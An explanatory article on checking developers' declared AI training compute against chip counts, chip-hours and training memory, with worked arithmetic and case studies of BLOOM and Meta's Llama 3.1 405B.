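# Checking declared AI training compute against hardware and memory

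## What a compute declaration states and what training memory can show

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as single multiplications or additions. Training a large language model can take 10^24 or 10^25 of them. A compute declaration is the developer's own statement of this total. Some developers publish the figure, and some have to report it to a regulator because a law attaches duties to every model above a certain number of FLOPs.

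Outsiders who want to check a declaration usually cannot see the computers or the logs, but they do have some physical facts to work with. A model of a given size needs a certain amount of memory while it trains, that memory sits in chips of known capacity, and each chip has a top speed. Whether these facts can confirm a declaration, or at least catch a false one, depends on what the declared number measures and what fills the memory.

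### What the number counts, and why laws use it

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Text enters as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. In one training step, the computers run a batch of tokens through the model, compare its prediction for each next token with the actual one, calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and then adjust all the parameters at once. The original transformer, introduced in 2017 and the basis for most language models since, was trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. The step and batch figures come from a worked example in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

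Accelerator chips do the arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many multiplications and additions at the same time. Each chip has its own fast memory. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), whereas training compute is a total number of FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so one A100 running at full speed for a week executes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

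Lawmakers have used total training compute to single out potentially dangerous models partly because developers can estimate it before training starts, and they do so because of the money at stake. Most alternatives come too late, since evaluating capabilities requires a trained model and counting users requires a released one. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. They cost more to train, so a high threshold spares small firms and university groups. Heim and Koessler estimate the hardware cost at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using a rental price they call optimistic. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26.

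Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve only as a first filter that triggers closer examination. Compute correlates with a model's error on its training task, that error correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk, but none of these links is tight. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise treats training compute as a useful stand-in until better measures mature. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* is more skeptical, arguing that if further training after the main run keeps yielding large gains for little compute, a future model could stay far below a threshold and still exceed the capabilities the threshold was meant to catch.

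That dispute is about whether the trigger is well chosen, which does not affect whether a declared number is true. Heim and Koessler count verifiability among the advantages of compute because a cloud company can see how much computing a customer used without looking at the model or the data. This argument is sound for developers who rent their chips but weaker for those who own them, as Meta and Google do. In those cases, an outsider may have little information beyond the declared figures and some arithmetic.

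### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method works from the model. Most of the arithmetic in a transformer consists of multiplying inputs by parameters and adding up the products, so each parameter costs about one multiplication and one addition per token, 2 FLOP, on the forward pass, the stage that turns the input into a prediction. For P parameters and D training tokens the forward passes come to 2PD. The backward pass, which traces the error back through the model to find out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much. At every layer the chips have to compute one set of gradients for the layer's weights and another for the layer's input, which the layer before it needs in turn, and as Epoch AI explains, each of these takes roughly as many operations as the forward pass did. That adds 4PD. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models, gives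 the sum in its guide *Transformer Math 101* (2023) as the basic equation for the cost of training a transformer:

C ≈ 2PD + 4PD = 6PD

A common rule of thumb, which EleutherAI also cites, is to train on twenty tokens per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters would then train on 1.4 trillion tokens, and its training compute would be C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

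This architecture-based estimate is approximate. The table that converts tokens into numbers contains parameters but performs no multiplications, and attention, which relates the tokens of a text to one another, does some work that P does not capture and that grows with the length of the text. The formula in this form also fits only dense transformers, which use every parameter to process every token. Declarations can also differ in how they count FLOP. Chips usually execute a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction. Epoch AI counts that instruction as two FLOP, to match how manufacturers report chip speeds, but some measuring software counts it as one, so a developer who relied on such software would unintentionally declare half the compute.

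The second method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak speed that goes into operations the model needs. If 1,024 A100 chips run for 53 days, about 4.58 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation, the product is again about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The figures agree because 53 days was chosen as the time the 70-billion-parameter run would take on that cluster. The run uses 1.3 million chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours each was busy. Cloud bills list this quantity.

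Utilisation, U, is the weakest part of the hardware-based estimate. Chips never reach their advertised speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. U also excludes operations that a developer repeats to save memory. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30 per cent for large language models when nothing better is available, but the published rates it collected vary widely: around 25 per cent for GPT-3, between 43 and 52 per cent for a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that set out to maximise the rate, and 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA. EleutherAI reports that its own software reaches 150 to 180 trillion FLOP/s on an A100, or 48 to 58 per cent of the peak, and suspects a fault in the set-up whenever the figure drops below 115 trillion, or 37 per cent. For the 1.3 million chip-hours above, raising U from 30 to 55 per cent raises the estimate from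 4.4 × 10^23 to 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP. A checker also has to know which number format the developer used, since H depends on it. Among the chips in the 2021 publications that Epoch AI surveyed, the average peak speed for 16-bit numbers was more than five times that for 32-bit numbers.

For these reasons Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, and to check the result against a hardware estimate. For the few models where it could do both, the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. The sample is small, and the estimates came from outsiders who had to guess at utilisation, so a developer with its own logs should come closer. Still, the figure suggests how much the two methods can differ when nobody has misreported anything. The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act describes both a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach. *Near-Term Verification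 Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) applies the hardware formula to the customers of cloud companies, using billed chip-hours and a default utilisation where the real one hasn't been measured.

Some inputs are also easier for outsiders to see than others. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can count P, but the released file does not record D. The manufacturer's data sheet lists the peak speed H. N, L and U describe events inside a data centre, so an outsider knows them only if somebody reports or measures them.

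### What fills the memory

Neither formula includes memory, but a run can't take place without enough of it. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, which take up 3 GB at two bytes each. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) report in *ZeRO* that the model still can't be trained with standard software on a chip with 32 GB of memory, and they explain what uses up the rest.

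Training has to keep more in memory than the weights. Developers commonly train in mixed precision, using 16-bit numbers for the forward and backward passes, because chips process those faster, and 32-bit numbers for the updates to the parameters. An individual update is often so small that it would be lost in 16-bit rounding, so the chips apply updates to a second, 32-bit copy of every parameter, called the master copy. The rule that turns gradients into updates is called the optimizer. The usual choice, Adam, stores two more 32-bit numbers for every parameter: a running average of past gradients (the first moment, or momentum) and a running average of their squares (the second moment, or variance). A 16-bit number occupies two bytes and a 32-bit number four, so the weights, gradients, master copy and two moments together take 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed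 Deep Learning* (Mehta, 2026) calculates the memory this requires for a model with 70 billion parameters; the table divides the paper's combined figure for the two moments equally between them.

| Model state | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam, first moment, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
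| Adam, second moment, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

These are the model states. For GPT-2 they take up 24 GB, eight times as much as the weights alone. Activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, need additional memory and bring GPT-2's total above 32 GB. The figure of 16 bytes per parameter depends on the number formats and optimizer used.

No single chip holds 1,120 GB, so the developer has to spread the states over many. Data parallelism, the simplest way to use many chips, does not reduce the memory each chip needs for the states, because every chip keeps a full copy. Each chip processes its own share of the batch, and the chips average their gradients at the end of the step. With 64 chips, the same 16 bytes per parameter are stored 64 times. Rajbhandari and colleagues noticed that a chip does not need all the states all of the time. Their method, ZeRO,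 divides the states among the chips in up to three stages.

In the first stage each chip keeps the optimizer values (the master copy and the two moments) for only its own slice of the parameters. It updates that slice and sends the new weights to the others. The second stage divides the gradients along the same lines, since a chip that updates one slice has no use for the gradients of the rest. The third stage divides the 16-bit weights themselves. A chip about to compute a layer receives that layer's weights from the chips that store them, uses them, and throws them away. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate the following memory per chip:

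| What the chips divide among themselves | Bytes per parameter on each of N chips | 7.5 billion parameters, 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 120 GB |
| Optimizer values | 4 + 12/N | 31.4 GB |
| Optimizer values and gradients | 2 + 14/N | 16.6 GB |
| Optimizer values, gradients and weights | 16/N | 1.9 GB |

The first two stages add no traffic between chips. The third increases it by half, because each layer's weights must be sent twice in every step, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. EleutherAI mostly stops at the first stage and splits the model itself across chips by other means, because the third stage required too much communication for its hardware at large scale.

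The bottom row of the table is the important one for checking a declaration. Developers often store more than one copy of some states, but however they divide the states, the cluster as a whole must hold at least one complete copy. Under the standard recipe, that copy takes 16 bytes per parameter.

### The memory minimum

The 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 GB, and a common size of data-centre chip has 80 GB, so the states fill 14 chips exactly. On eight such chips, even with everything divided, each would have to hold 140 GB. In general, N chips with M bytes of memory each have room for the states of a model with P parameters only if N × M is at least 16P:

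N ≥ 16P / M

Fourteen chips is the memory minimum, and a real run needs more because that leaves no space for activations or for the temporary buffers that the chips use to exchange data. Memory also fragments, leaving free space in pieces too small to use. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw extreme cases in which training ran out of usable memory while over 30 per cent of it was still free. If 30 per cent of each chip's memory were wasted, the 70-billion-parameter model would need 20 chips before storing any activations. Since all these factors increase the memory needed, a genuine run on the standard recipe may need far more than the minimum but cannot need less.

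The inequality can therefore rule out some combinations of parameter count, chip count and training recipe. Suppose a developer declares that it trained a 70-billion-parameter model on eight 80 GB chips. Those chips hold 640 GB, which under the standard recipe is enough for the states of at most 40 billion parameters. The declaration could still be true if the developer kept the optimizer values in the ordinary memory of the host computers or used fewer bytes per parameter, so a checker should ask about both before alleging anything.

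Training memory otherwise shows little about total compute, because the model states take up the same space from the first day of training to the last, while compute accumulates over time. The memory minimum depends on P and M, but not on the number of tokens D or the duration L. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Training it on 14 trillion takes ten times as much compute, but the model states still occupy 1,120 GB. The model would pass the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP at about 24 trillion tokens, with no change in its memory.

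A model can fit in a cluster's memory even when the cluster is too slow to train it in a practical amount of time. With all three stages of ZeRO, Rajbhandari and colleagues could fit a trillion-parameter model on 1,024 of their chips, using about 16 GB per chip. They did not propose training one because they expected it to take more than a year. On models of 100 billion parameters, they measured about 38 trillion FLOP/s per chip. At that speed, 1,024 chips execute about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, which by the 6PD formula is enough to train a trillion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 trillion tokens, would take close to a century.

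Similarly, the 14 chips, if they were A100s at 40 per cent utilisation, would need more than ten years to process the 1.4 trillion tokens that 1,024 chips process in 53 days. Developers choose the size of a cluster mainly by how long they are willing to wait, so real clusters tend to be much larger than the minimum. Knowing the duration helps a little. If a checker is sure that the run lasted 53 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and knows only that it used at least 14 chips, then the compute was at least 8 × 10^21 FLOP. This lower bound is correct but too low to be useful, since the run on 1,024 chips used about 73 times as much.

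### Inconsistent, understated and undeclared

The evidence a checker needs depends on the fault they suspect. A declaration is inconsistent if its figures cannot all be true. It is understated if the figures are consistent with each other but lower than the true values. The declaration may also be missing, because the developer never reported the run.

Inconsistency is where arithmetic does best, and the memory minimum is one test for it. A sharper one comes from putting the two compute formulas side by side and solving for utilisation:

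U = 6PD / (N × L × H)

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model declares 1.4 trillion tokens and 53 days, but only 256 A100s. The declaration passes the memory test, since 256 is well over the minimum of 14. However, the implied utilisation is 161 per cent, and no chip can exceed its peak rate, so the declared tokens, days or chips must be wrong. A utilisation of 75 per cent would be possible but suspicious, given the rates that large training teams have published. The test requires only a data sheet and a declaration that gives its inputs, so it can't be applied to a declaration that gives only total compute.

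A compute threshold gives developers a reason to understate, and understatement is much harder to catch this way. A developer who trained on 14 trillion tokens can declare 1.4 trillion and cut the chip-hours by the same factor. The two estimates then agree, the utilisation looks normal and the chip count clears the minimum, but the declared compute is a tenth of the actual compute. Others can check P relatively easily from the released weights and N by counting machines, so a dishonest developer would do best to report those accurately and understate L and D, which memory does not constrain. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a cruder version, in which a developer with its own data centre claims that 80 per cent of the capacity serves users and 20 per cent does training, when the whole facility is working on one large run. A run of 10^25 FLOP would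 then appear as 2 × 10^24. The developer could also present consecutive parts of a single run as several unrelated runs. Every part would satisfy the memory minimum, because every part trains the same model on the same chips. Exposing any of this requires a record that the developer did not write, such as a cloud company's bill or a meter reading.

If a developer never reports a training run, the checker has no figures to test and has to start with the chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, are fairly optimistic about this approach. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, their speed and memory are measurable, and a cluster's specifications indicate whether it could carry out a given run. They concede that an operator might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that inspectors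 cannot tell what a data centre's computers are doing just by seeing the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, and they describe a procedure called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier confirms as many entries as possible, and the two then work out whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

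Whether an audit can detect the remainder depends on its size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a small fraction of all AI compute could fall within the verification's margin of error. The example run used 1.3 million chip-hours, which is 0.15 per cent of the 876 million that an operator with 100,000 chips has in a year. An audit accurate to one per cent would miss it. A run of 10^25 FLOP on the same chips at the same utilisation would take about 22 million chip-hours, or 2.5 per cent of the year's total, and the same audit should detect it.

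A site with fewer than 16P/M chips cannot hold the model by itself, so the memory minimum rules out a small site only if it works alone. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, which links chips at separate locations into one run, to let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. They think it may be necessary to monitor even relatively small data centres against a well-resourced state.

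## BLOOM: a documented run that tests the memory arithmetic

Few developers publish enough to test both compute formulas and the memory account on the same model. BigScience, an open research collaboration, did so in 2022 with BLOOM, a language model that covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Its funders included the French government and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. BLOOM is small by present standards, with training compute of about 4 per cent of the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP. The team released the architecture, the token count, the chip-hours, the training logs and the saved files, so an outsider can compare the result of each calculation with a figure from a separate source.

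The team trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, using 384 A100 chips with 80 GB of memory each. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model, reports a total of 1,082,990 chip-hours. The model card, a fact sheet that BigScience (2022) released with the weights, gives the exact parameter count as 176,247,271,424.

### What the saved files contain

Developers periodically save a checkpoint of a run to disk so that they can restart it after a failure. To resume training, the chips need the 16-bit weights, the 32-bit master copy and Adam's two moments, but not the gradients, which they recalculate in every step. A full checkpoint should therefore contain 14 of the standard recipe's 16 bytes per parameter.

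The model card lists the weights alone at 329 GB and the full checkpoint at 2.3 TB. Neither figure matches the memory arithmetic if a gigabyte is a billion bytes and a terabyte is a trillion. Dividing 329 billion bytes by 176.2 billion parameters gives 1.87 bytes per parameter, but a 16-bit number takes exactly two. The mismatch arises because many programs use "GB" for 2^30 bytes, properly a gibibyte (GiB), which is 7.4 per cent larger than a billion bytes. A tebibyte (TiB) is 10 per cent larger than a terabyte.

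| Published size | Bytes per parameter, decimal units | Bytes per parameter, binary units | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 329 GB | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Full checkpoint, 2.3 TB | 13.0 | 14.3 | 14 |

The files are in BigScience's repository *bloom-optimizer-states*, which is listed at 2.51 TB. That is 14.2 bytes per parameter, or 2.28 TiB, which rounds to the card's figure. The repository must contain the weights as well as the optimizer values it is named for, because the optimizer values alone would take up only 2.11 TB.

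The files are still about 43 GB larger than they would be at 14 bytes per parameter. One possible reason is the table that converts tokens into numbers, which has 3.6 billion parameters. BLOOM uses this table again at the end of the model to turn the result back into a token, and different chips hold the first and last layers. If both groups of chips saved their own optimizer values for the table, the duplicate would take 43 GB. The match may be a coincidence, but the estimate is still right to within 2 per cent, and confusing the units would cause a much larger error.

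A full checkpoint is better evidence of the training recipe than a developer's description, because anyone who opens the files can see which number formats and optimizer the developer used. A developer who claimed to have needed fewer chips because its optimizer used less memory could prove its choice of optimizer this way. Like the model states in memory, the files stay the same size throughout a run, so BigScience's checkpoint from step 5,000 is as large as the one from step 95,000.

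The files also cannot confirm the two bytes for gradients, because they contain no gradients. BLOOM probably used four bytes instead. The team report that they accumulated gradients in 32-bit (four-byte) precision for stability, after earlier experiments with a 104-billion-parameter model had diverged. This would bring the model states to 18 bytes per parameter.

### Thirty-six chips needed, 384 used

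At 16 bytes per parameter, BLOOM's model states occupy 2.82 TB, so training needs at least 36 chips with 80 GB of memory each. At 18 bytes, the minimum is 40 chips. BigScience used 384, roughly ten times either minimum. The declaration passes the memory test easily, but a declaration of 50 or 5,000 chips would also pass, because the test only sets a minimum.

Another published figure matches the 16 bytes per parameter only by coincidence. On a project page that BigScience (2022) put up during the run, the team wrote that one copy of the model took 48 chips, with 60 GB in use on each. That is 2.88 TB in total, or 16.3 bytes per parameter, but much of it was not model states. The 384 chips held eight copies of the model, and the team used the first stage of ZeRO, which divides the optimizer values among all eight. Each chip therefore held 4 + 12/8 = 5.5 bytes for each of its 3.7 billion parameters,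 or about 20 GB. With 32-bit gradients the figure is 28 GB. Either way, model states took up less than half of the 60 GB.

### What the activations need

Most discussions of training memory stop at the model states because those are easy to count. Activations are harder, since they depend on how much text the chips process at once and on what the software chooses to keep. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, went through a transformer layer operation by operation and added up everything the backward pass will need. For one layer that is not divided among chips, with 16-bit activations, their total in bytes is:

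sbh(34 + 5as/h)

Here, s is the length of a text sequence in tokens, and b is the number of sequences the chips process together. The width of the model, h, is how many numbers represent each token, and a is the number of attention calculations, called heads, that each layer runs side by side. For BLOOM, s is 2,048, h is 14,336 and a is 112. With a single sequence, sbh is 29.4 million and 5as/h is exactly 80. One layer then needs 114 × 29.4 million bytes, or 3.35 GB, and BLOOM has 70 layers.

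| What a layer keeps for the backward pass | Bytes per layer | BLOOM, 70 layers, one sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention block, apart from the scores | 11sbh | 23 GB |
| Feed-forward block (two large matrix multiplications) | 19sbh | 39 GB |
| Normalisation steps | 4sbh | 8 GB |
| Attention scores for every pair of tokens | 5as²b | 164 GB |
| Total | sbh(34 + 5as/h) | 234 GB |

The attention scores take up the most memory because each head has a score for every pair of tokens. Their memory grows with the square of the sequence length, while the rest grows linearly.

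The formula's figure is too high for BLOOM because it allows for dropout, which BigScience did not use. Dropout switches off random parts of the model during training and has to record which parts it switched off. Leaving out those records reduces the figure from 234 GB to 197 GB. Without dropout, the attention scores before and after that step are also identical, so software that keeps only one copy of them needs 132 GB. That is still more than one chip can hold, and it covers only a single sequence of 2,048 tokens, while each of BLOOM's training steps used 2,048 sequences.

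Pipeline parallelism, which splits the layers among groups of chips, does not reduce the activation memory that the first group needs. To keep every group busy, the first group has to start on new sequences before the earlier ones have finished the backward pass. Korthikanti and colleagues show that with p groups, the first holds activations for p batches at once, so it stores as much as if it had all the layers and one batch. Tensor parallelism, which divides the work inside each layer among several chips, does reduce the activation memory on each chip.

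The usual remedy in 2022 was full recomputation. The chips keep only the input to each layer, which takes 2sbh bytes, and discard the rest. When the backward pass reaches a layer, they rerun that layer's forward pass to recover the discarded values. For BLOOM this reduces 234 GB to 4.1 GB, plus up to 3.3 GB of working space for the layer being rebuilt.

Korthikanti and colleagues proposed an alternative that takes fewer operations. They recompute only the attention scores, which take up a lot of memory but need few operations to recalculate, and keep everything else. For GPT-3, whose 5as/h is also 80, they calculate that this saves 70 per cent of the activation memory and adds 2.7 per cent to the operations. Later attention software made this standard. FlashAttention, a widely used program for the attention step, discards the scores during the forward pass and recalculates them during the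 backward pass. This removes the second term of the formula, so a model of BLOOM's dimensions would need 70 GB per sequence. The recalculation adds a small number of operations. The backward pass through attention takes about 2.5 times as many operations as the forward pass, compared with twice as many for ordinary matrix multiplication, according to *SlimPack* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

Activations for the same model and sequence can thus need between 4 and 234 GB, depending on a software setting that outsiders can't determine from the released weights. The memory minimum leaves activations out because a checker who added a fixed allowance for them would sometimes reject an honest declaration.

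### Work done and work counted

Full recomputation also adds 2PD operations by repeating the forward pass, so the chips execute 8PD although the model requires only 6PD. Korthikanti and colleagues found that full recomputation lengthened their own training runs by 30 to 40 per cent.

They therefore report two kinds of utilisation. Model utilisation is the U of the hardware formula, while hardware utilisation counts everything the chips execute, including repeats. On a GPT-3-sized model with 64 A100s, their method reached 51.4 per cent model utilisation and 52.8 per cent hardware utilisation, and a training step took 13.75 seconds. With full recomputation, the step took 18.13 seconds, which works out at 39 per cent model utilisation. Hardware utilisation stayed near 52 per cent, so about a quarter of the chips' work was repetition.

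A counter on the chip would record 8PD, while the developer would correctly declare 6PD, because the European Commission's guidelines leave recomputation out of the declared figure. A metered figure a third higher than the declared one therefore need not mean that the developer has understated its compute.

BLOOM shows the gap in a real run. With 366 billion training tokens, 6PD is 3.87 × 10^23 FLOP. P includes BLOOM's token table because the table is also used for multiplications at the output. The run's 1,082,990 chip-hours are 3.9 billion chip-seconds, which at the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s could have yielded 1.22 × 10^24 FLOP. The implied model utilisation is therefore 32 per cent, or 99 trillion FLOP/s per chip. But the model card gives a training speed of about 150 trillion FLOP/s per chip, and the paper reports 156 trillion, half the peak, for the fastest configuration.

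| Basis | Total FLOP | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6PD, the operations the model requires | 3.9 × 10^23 | 99 | 32% |
| 8PD, with full recomputation | 5.2 × 10^23 | 132 | 42% |
| Chip-hours at the published speed | 5.8 × 10^23 | 150 | 48% |

Multiplying the chip-hours by the published speed would overestimate BLOOM's compute by 50 per cent. Using Epoch AI's default utilization of 30 per cent instead, which is not based on data from this run, gives an estimate within 6 per cent.

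The published speed almost certainly includes recomputation. If 150 trillion FLOP/s counted only necessary operations, the chips would have had to be idle for a third of the run. The team reported one or two chip failures a week, spare machines that took over automatically, and a few stoppages of five to ten hours, which is too little downtime to explain that. If the figure includes recomputation, the unexplained loss falls to about 12 per cent. Part of that is attention work that neither 6PD nor 8PD covers, and part is lost time.

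The declared chip-hours seem to include time lost to stoppages. Weights & Biases' *BLOOM*, a news post by a company that makes software for tracking training runs, puts the final run at 117 days. Running 384 chips for 117 days gives 1.08 million chip-hours, which matches the declared total only if no stoppages are subtracted. The paper's rounder figure of "about 3.5 months" would give only 0.98 million. The opening line of BigScience's project page gives 416 chips because it includes 32 spares, and using that count would make the estimate 8 per cent too high.

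The token count also needs care, even in a run as open as this one. The right value for D is 366 billion, because the formula counts all tokens processed, including repeats. BigScience's training text came to 341 billion tokens. The team then trained on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text, because research that appeared during the run suggested that large models benefit from more data. They had set up the learning-rate schedule, which gradually shrinks the updates to the parameters, for 410 billion tokens. The final checkpoint comes from step 95,000, which would mean 398 billion tokens at the full batch of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, unless the early steps used smaller batches, as they often do in large runs. These figures all come from BigScience's own documents, and the largest is 20 per cent above the smallest.

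BigScience then trained BLOOMZ, a variant that follows instructions, on another 13 billion tokens, which adds 3.6 per cent to the compute if the two count as the same model. The experiments and smaller models that preceded the final run used much more compute than BLOOMZ. According to BigScience's summary of a carbon footprint study by Luccioni and colleagues, the final run accounts for about 37 per cent of the project's computing emissions and everything else, including intermediate models and evaluation, for 63 per cent.

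The same summary gives the energy that training consumed as 433 MWh. Dividing this by 1,082,990 chip-hours gives 400 watts, the maximum power for which Nvidia rates this type of A100. The energy figure looks like the declared chip-hours multiplied by that rating, so it can't serve as an independent check on them. A reading from an electricity meter could, because the training software doesn't control the meter.

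### Predicting memory when the configuration is known

A calculation by hand gets within a factor of about two of the 60 GB that BLOOM used on each chip. The model states take 20 to 28 GB, and full recomputation with one sequence at a time adds about 7 GB, which leaves 25 GB or more unexplained. The chips may have processed several sequences together, and they also need buffers for exchanging data. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, for which a 32-bit buffer that gathers all the gradients takes 6 GB. For a BLOOM chip's 3.7 billion parameters, such a buffer would take 15 GB. Accounting for the full 60 GB requires knowing how the software was set up.

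Engineers who run shared clusters need more accurate predictions than that, because a job that exceeds a chip's memory crashes. *xMem* (Shi, Pezaros and Elkhatib, 2025) cites reports from Microsoft and Meta that attribute 9 per cent of training failures to running out of memory. Several research groups have therefore built programs that estimate a job's peak memory before it starts, and have measured how accurate the estimates are.

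The best result comes from the simulator in SlimPack, which uses the whole configuration of the run. SlimPack arranges texts of very different lengths into balanced batches. Its simulator follows the run event by event, adding up weights, optimizer values, activations and temporary buffers as the schedule allocates and releases them. Liu and colleagues tested it on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model spread over 16 chips with 80 GB of memory each. The mean error over eleven training steps was 1.6 per cent. The prediction was always slightly low, which they attributed to items the simulator leaves out, such as communication buffers.

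That test compared the prediction with the memory that data occupied, but a chip usually has more than that in use. PyTorch, the standard software for training, requests memory from the chip in large blocks, fills them piece by piece, and keeps a block for later even if it is partly empty. Shi and colleagues show that the total memory reserved is sensitive to timing. In one example, releasing a single piece of data earlier reduces the blocks needed from 196 MB to 118 MB, with identical contents. Moving the line of code that clears the old gradients has a similar effect. Their estimator, xMem, runs the first three training steps on an ordinary processor, records every request for memory, and replays the record through a copy of PyTorch's allocation rules. In 5,209 runs with 25 models, it reduced the median relative error by 91 per cent compared with earlier estimators.

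Programs that know less do worse. Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management*, compared three designs on A100 chips with 40 GB:

- Horus applies a formula to summary statistics of the model. It overestimated consistently on simple networks, because it takes no account of the ways in which training software reuses memory, and on real models it erred in both directions.
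- FakeTensor, a PyTorch tool, passes the dimensions of the data through the model without storing any data. Over 2,030 configurations of image models the median error was 1.16 GB. In one run in twenty it was more than 3.8 GB, and in about one in two hundred more than 8 GB. It tended to guess low, and for many transformers it produced no estimate at all.
- GPUMemNet, the team's own program, is a neural network trained on measurements from thousands of artificial models. It assigns a job to a memory range instead of predicting a number. For simple networks it chose the right 1 GB range at least 95 per cent of the time. For transformers the ranges had to be 8 GB wide, a fifth of the chip, and it was right in 86 to 88 per cent of cases.

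GPUMemNet's largest error on real models came with GPT-2, which contains a type of layer missing from GPUMemNet's training data. The team also warn that any change in the training software can make the measurements obsolete. The largest transformer in their data has 3.1 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of BLOOM's, and GPUMemNet handles only plain data parallelism. Its error rates are therefore weak evidence about a run that divides a model among 48 chips.

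The accuracy of these programs depends on what information the checker has. An auditor with the developer's training script and settings could plausibly predict the memory per chip to within a few per cent and compare it with a reading from the cluster. A mismatch would suggest that the developer had trained a different model, or the same model with different settings. An outsider with only the published architecture is limited to an estimate like the hand calculation above.

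## Llama 3.1 405B: a cluster two hundred times the memory minimum

BigScience trained BLOOM on about ten times as many chips as it needed to hold the model states. Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense language model with downloadable weights, on two hundred times as many chips as its model states needed. The run used almost a hundred times BLOOM's training compute and nearly four times the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP. Meta published enough detail for outsiders to apply both compute formulas, and the results differ by more than rounding error.

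### What Meta declared

Most of the figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024). The chip-hours come from Meta's model card for the Llama 3.1 family.

| Quantity | Declared figure | Where Meta gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | Paper |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | Paper |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Paper |
| Chips | Up to 16,384 H100s, 80 GB each | Paper |
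| Model utilisation | 38 to 43 per cent | Paper |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | Model card |

The parameter count is easy to confirm, since the published dimensions (126 layers, a width of 16,384, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and so on) multiply out to 405.8 billion. The architecture-based estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, which rounds to the declared total. This agreement is weak evidence for the total, because Meta probably used the same formula. Meta is also the only source for the token count, since it did not release the training data.

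A checker can compare that estimate with the 30.84 million chip-hours Meta declared for the 405B model. The card also lists 39.3 million chip-hours, but that total includes two smaller models. A checker can't calculate the declared figure from the size of the full cluster, because Meta added chips as training went on, according to *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta engineers. All 16,384 chips running together would have reached 30.84 million chip-hours in 78 days, so the actual run must have lasted longer. The paper describes it as taking "several months". Multiplying the full cluster by four months would give 47 million chip-hours, about 50% more than Meta declared.

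### Eighty-one chips and thirty-seven years

At 16 bytes per parameter, the model states occupy 6.48 TB, which exactly fills 81 chips of 80 GB. Meta accumulated the gradients in 32-bit numbers, as BigScience did, which raises the minimum to 18 bytes per parameter and 92 chips. The full cluster had 202 times as many chips as the lower minimum and 178 times as many as the higher one.

An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, 81 of them would take 1.18 billion seconds, or about 37 years, to perform the declared compute, even if they had enough memory for activations.

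Meta's engineers did have to plan around memory. According to Chu and colleagues, the engineers spread each copy of the model over 128 chips. The eight chips in each server shared the work inside every layer, and 16 servers each took a portion of the layers. The engineers chose 16 to make the model fit. The cluster's 16,384 chips held 128 copies of the weights, all working on different text.

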